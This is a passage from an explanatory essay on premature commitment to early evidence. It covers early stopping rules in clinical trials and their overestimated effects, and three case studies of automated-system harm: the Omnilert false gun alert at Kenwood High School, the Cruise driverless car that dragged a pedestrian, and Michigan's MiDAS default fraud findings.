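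*The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, a guideline for veterinary researchers, gives a 23% chance of a false positive after five looks at the data. That figure would be right if each look used only new patients. About half of false positives make the treatment look beneficial, and the rest make it look harmful.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in 1979. Their limits demand very strong evidence at the first look and relax as the trial goes on. The limits apply to z, the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level needs a z of 1.96. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming limit at look *k* is

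z(k) = 2.04 × √(5/k).

The last column of the table compares the effect researchers must observe at each look with the effect they would need at the end.

| Look | Share of patients | Limit on z | Equivalent p-value | Observed effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 5 times |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 1.67 times |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 1.25 times |
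| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 1 |

These limits keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The last limit is close to 1.96, so the earlier looks make very little difference to a trial that runs to its planned end. But a trial can stop at the first look only if the treatment appears at least five times as effective as it would need to at the end, so the published estimate from a trial that stops then will nearly always be too high.

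Trials without such limits run a greater risk. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, researchers who take unplanned looks after very few events (outcomes the trial counts, such as deaths or heart attacks) are likely to see the data at a random extreme.

### How far stopped trials overstate the benefit

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. Reviewers judged how well the trials matched without seeing their results.

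For each trial, the researchers calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a cut of about 43%. If the completed trials found no effect, the stopped trials would report a cut of 29%.

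The largest gaps came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. Trials with a formal stopping rule at first seemed to exaggerate less, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of events, so a rule gave no clear protection to a trial that stopped with little data. The gap was also similar whether the stopped trials came early or late in the research on a question, so a tendency for early studies to enrol more responsive patients doesn't explain it.

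For 39 of the 63 questions (62%), the completed trials together showed no statistically significant benefit. A set of small trials can miss a real effect, so this does not mean that 62% of the decisions to stop were wrong. When Bassler and colleagues added the stopped trials to the analysis, only 16 questions lacked a significant benefit. That figure is too favourable because it includes the stopped trials' exaggerated results.

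### Exaggerated estimates and wrong decisions

Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had already answered this line of criticism in *Stopping Clinical Trials Early for Benefit* (2009), where they argued that the bias is small when a trial follows well-designed stopping limits. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler, Montori and colleagues maintained that trials stopped early overestimate effects on average, perhaps by a lot when there are few events.

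A simple calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a treatment prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, and researchers design a trial with a 90% chance of detecting that effect. They analyse the results halfway through, using the O'Brien-Fleming limit for two looks, and again at the end. About 31% of such trials stop halfway, with an average estimate of 30 deaths prevented per 1,000. The other 69% continue, and their average estimate is about 18, because the trials with the most favourable early results have already stopped. The average over all the trials is 21.5, only 8% too high, so the rule is nearly unbiased. But a doctor who reads only about the trials that stopped early will expect 50% more benefit than the treatment gives.

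In this example, the estimated benefit in the stopped trials is 68% higher than in the completed ones but only 49% higher than the true benefit. A comparison with completed trials can therefore make the exaggeration look worse than it is. Schou and Marschner (2011) studied this problem in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* by examining how estimates change when reviewers leave out the stopped trials. This problem affects the comparison by Bassler and colleagues only where the completed trials could also have stopped early, and 43% of those trials reported having a monitoring committee. Publication bias works in the opposite direction, because trials with positive findings are more likely to be published. The completed trials may therefore overstate benefits too, which would make the gap look smaller.

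A trial can also exaggerate a treatment's effect and still reach the right decision. In the example, every trial that stops halfway correctly concludes that the treatment works, and fewer than 1% of them would have lost statistical significance if they had continued. If the treatment has no effect, about one trial in 390 stops halfway for benefit. About four in ten of those trials would have reached the correct result if they had run to the end, which makes them clear cases of premature commitment.

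How far to trust a stopped trial therefore depends on how many of the tested treatments work. If each effective treatment prevents 20 deaths per 1,000, about 93% of the trials that stop halfway are testing a treatment that works when one in ten does, but only about 55% are when one in 100 does. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, made a similar assumption when they simulated a million trials in which 1% of drugs had an effect like that of the blood thinner warfarin. The martingale argument, that a correct probability isn't expected to fall after an alarm, doesn't apply to a trial's raw estimate, because that estimate isn't adjusted for how rare large effects are.

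### What continuing a trial costs

If the trial in the example still has to enrol 2,000 patients and half go into the control group, finishing it will lead to about 20 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. In *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, Mueller, Montori and colleagues recognise that researchers may feel obliged to stop for the sake of their patients, but see serious ethical problems in doing so because trials that stop early overstate the treatment's effect.

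Stopping a trial early also leaves less evidence about side effects. If a treatment causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 39% after treating 1,000 patients and 63% after 2,000. The PetSORT guideline warns that a trial stopped early may miss even fairly common harms.

A committee can sometimes close a trial to new patients instead of stopping it outright, and keep following those already enrolled. Nobody else then enters the control group, and the trial still produces some evidence. The committee can also wait for the next scheduled analysis. Under either option, the existing control patients go without the treatment, so they miss its benefit if the early result is right.

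### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

People know about the next three cases because they went badly. The cases show in detail how an automated system's error led to harm, but not how often premature commitment occurs, because they leave out alarms that were right or that someone corrected in time.

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was holding a bag of crisps while waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, an AI gun-detection system connected to the school's cameras, flagged him. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

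| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

In WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student says officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. According to the lawsuit, they handcuffed and searched all four teenagers in the group. The Baltimore Banner reports that the student is now in therapy and avoids the benches where he had been sitting. A later article, CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline, the lawsuit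 and Omnilert's statement place it within about two minutes of the alert.

The evidence that would have prevented this was available 11 minutes before the principal's call. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found, as quoted by The Baltimore Banner, that the principal opened the alert on a phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general thought that anyone zooming in like this could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer claims that the principal overrode it. The students sued in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on the lawsuit.

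On the inspector general's account, later evidence was lost here in the simplest way, because the person acting on the alarm was no longer reading incoming information. The alert also latched in practice, meaning that it stayed in effect despite the cancellation. The principal passed the alert to the school's officer, who passed it to the precinct, but the cancellation was never sent along that route. The inspector general found that the district loses control of its notifications once the police become involved.

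The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the lawsuit. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Most alerts may have carried lower ratings, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were badly calibrated. An alert can also be correct without requiring a call, for example when a camera detects a police officer's own gun, so the figure doesn't establish the lawsuit's claim, reported in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, that over 99% of the alerts were false. Still, a person who receives an unreviewed alert should expect the reviewers to cancel it.

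A holding action would have been easy, because one call to the safety office in the 15 minutes between the cancellation and the dispatch would have settled the question. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. The committee represents the students, so it has a side in the dispute, but these measures would have addressed what went wrong whichever account of the principal's actions is correct.

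The district could also send each alert only to its reviewers until they have made a decision. If the gun had been real, this would have given the rest of the staff up to two minutes less to lock doors and move students, and a gunman can kill several people in that time. The dispatch check would have caused less delay, because officers could have set off while the dispatcher made the call.

Omnilert has reason to worry about delay and missed detections. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company calls missing a real gun the worst possible outcome, but also accepts that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that Omnilert's system raised no alert before a gunman killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company's chief executive said the weapon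 had not been visible to the cameras. The system missed the gun rather than clearing an alert too early, so a slower review would have made no difference.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the causes of what followed. Koopman (2024), who analysed the published report, describes Exponent's part as a redacted 86-page technical document. Cruise commissioned the report, which is a reason for some caution, but several of its main findings count against the company.

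The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It then hit her and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car moved off with the woman pinned between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

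The software made several mistakes at once. According to Carrier Management (2024), it failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. According to Exponent's report, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The car was therefore still receiving new evidence after it had misjudged the crash, but the evidence did not change what it did. This comes closest to the monitor that keeps reading without correcting its view. Unlike a monitor that interprets everything as guilt, the car failed because its software did not recognise what the camera showed. If the car had waited another ten seconds and run the same software on the same images, it might well have reached the same conclusion.

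The pause would have needed to bring in a different kind of evidence, most obviously from a person looking at the camera images or a bystander telling Cruise what had happened. The car could have waited for that evidence by staying where it was. Pulling over normally seems a safe way to wait too, because it gets a damaged car out of traffic, but its effect on a person underneath could not be undone. Staying put would have spared the woman the dragging, though she would still have been hit twice and trapped.

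If the crash had been a side impact, waiting would have left the car in a traffic lane, where another driver might have hit it or an ambulance might have had to go around it. These risks are usually much smaller than the risk to a trapped person. If driving over or dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is far higher than that after the car hits a pedestrian it has just been tracking.

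Cruise was also slow to correct its account of the crash. It first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it had then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of that omission.

### Fraud findings by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. Former claimants described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case in which an appeals court allowed their main due-process claim to proceed in 2019. They said MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two disagreed. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system automatically determined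 that they had committed fraud.

Honest people could easily fail this test. The claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

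The Michigan Supreme Court's 2019 opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* describes one man's case. Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from October 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency told him he had not been entitled to them and accused him of fraud. By mid-2015 it had taken his tax refunds, and that autumn it declared its findings void.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. By 2017, it had concluded that 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier and smaller part of the review. Of 22,589 findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure how much human involvement helped. Some people in the overturned cases may also have been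 overpaid because of an honest mistake, and would still have owed part of the debt even though they hadn't committed fraud.

These error rates don't show how many findings would have changed if the claimant had answered. But where earnings had been spread over the wrong weeks, a payslip or a call to the employer could have settled the matter. That evidence existed, and the agency closed the case before seeing it.

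MiDAS deferred judgement to the extent that it sent a questionnaire and waited until a deadline for a reply. If none came, it treated the silence as grounds for a fraud finding by default. This default was the problem, because an honest person who never saw the questionnaire would be just as silent as a guilty one. If both are equally likely not to reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability of fraud.

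A better default would have been to keep the case open and delay collection until the claimant had replied or staff had checked the employer's records. The agency could have stopped further payments in doubtful cases, although that can harm honest people who depend on them. During the delay, some people who had committed fraud would have spent the money, moved away or become harder to trace. Suppose this made 10% of genuine debts uncollectable. Of 100 automatic findings at the 85% error rate, about 15 would be genuine, so the state would lose about 1.5 debts. But it would have had a chance to stop 85 wrongful findings before collecting anything.

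By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million, but a refund doesn't restore a home that someone lost in the meantime or undo a bankruptcy.
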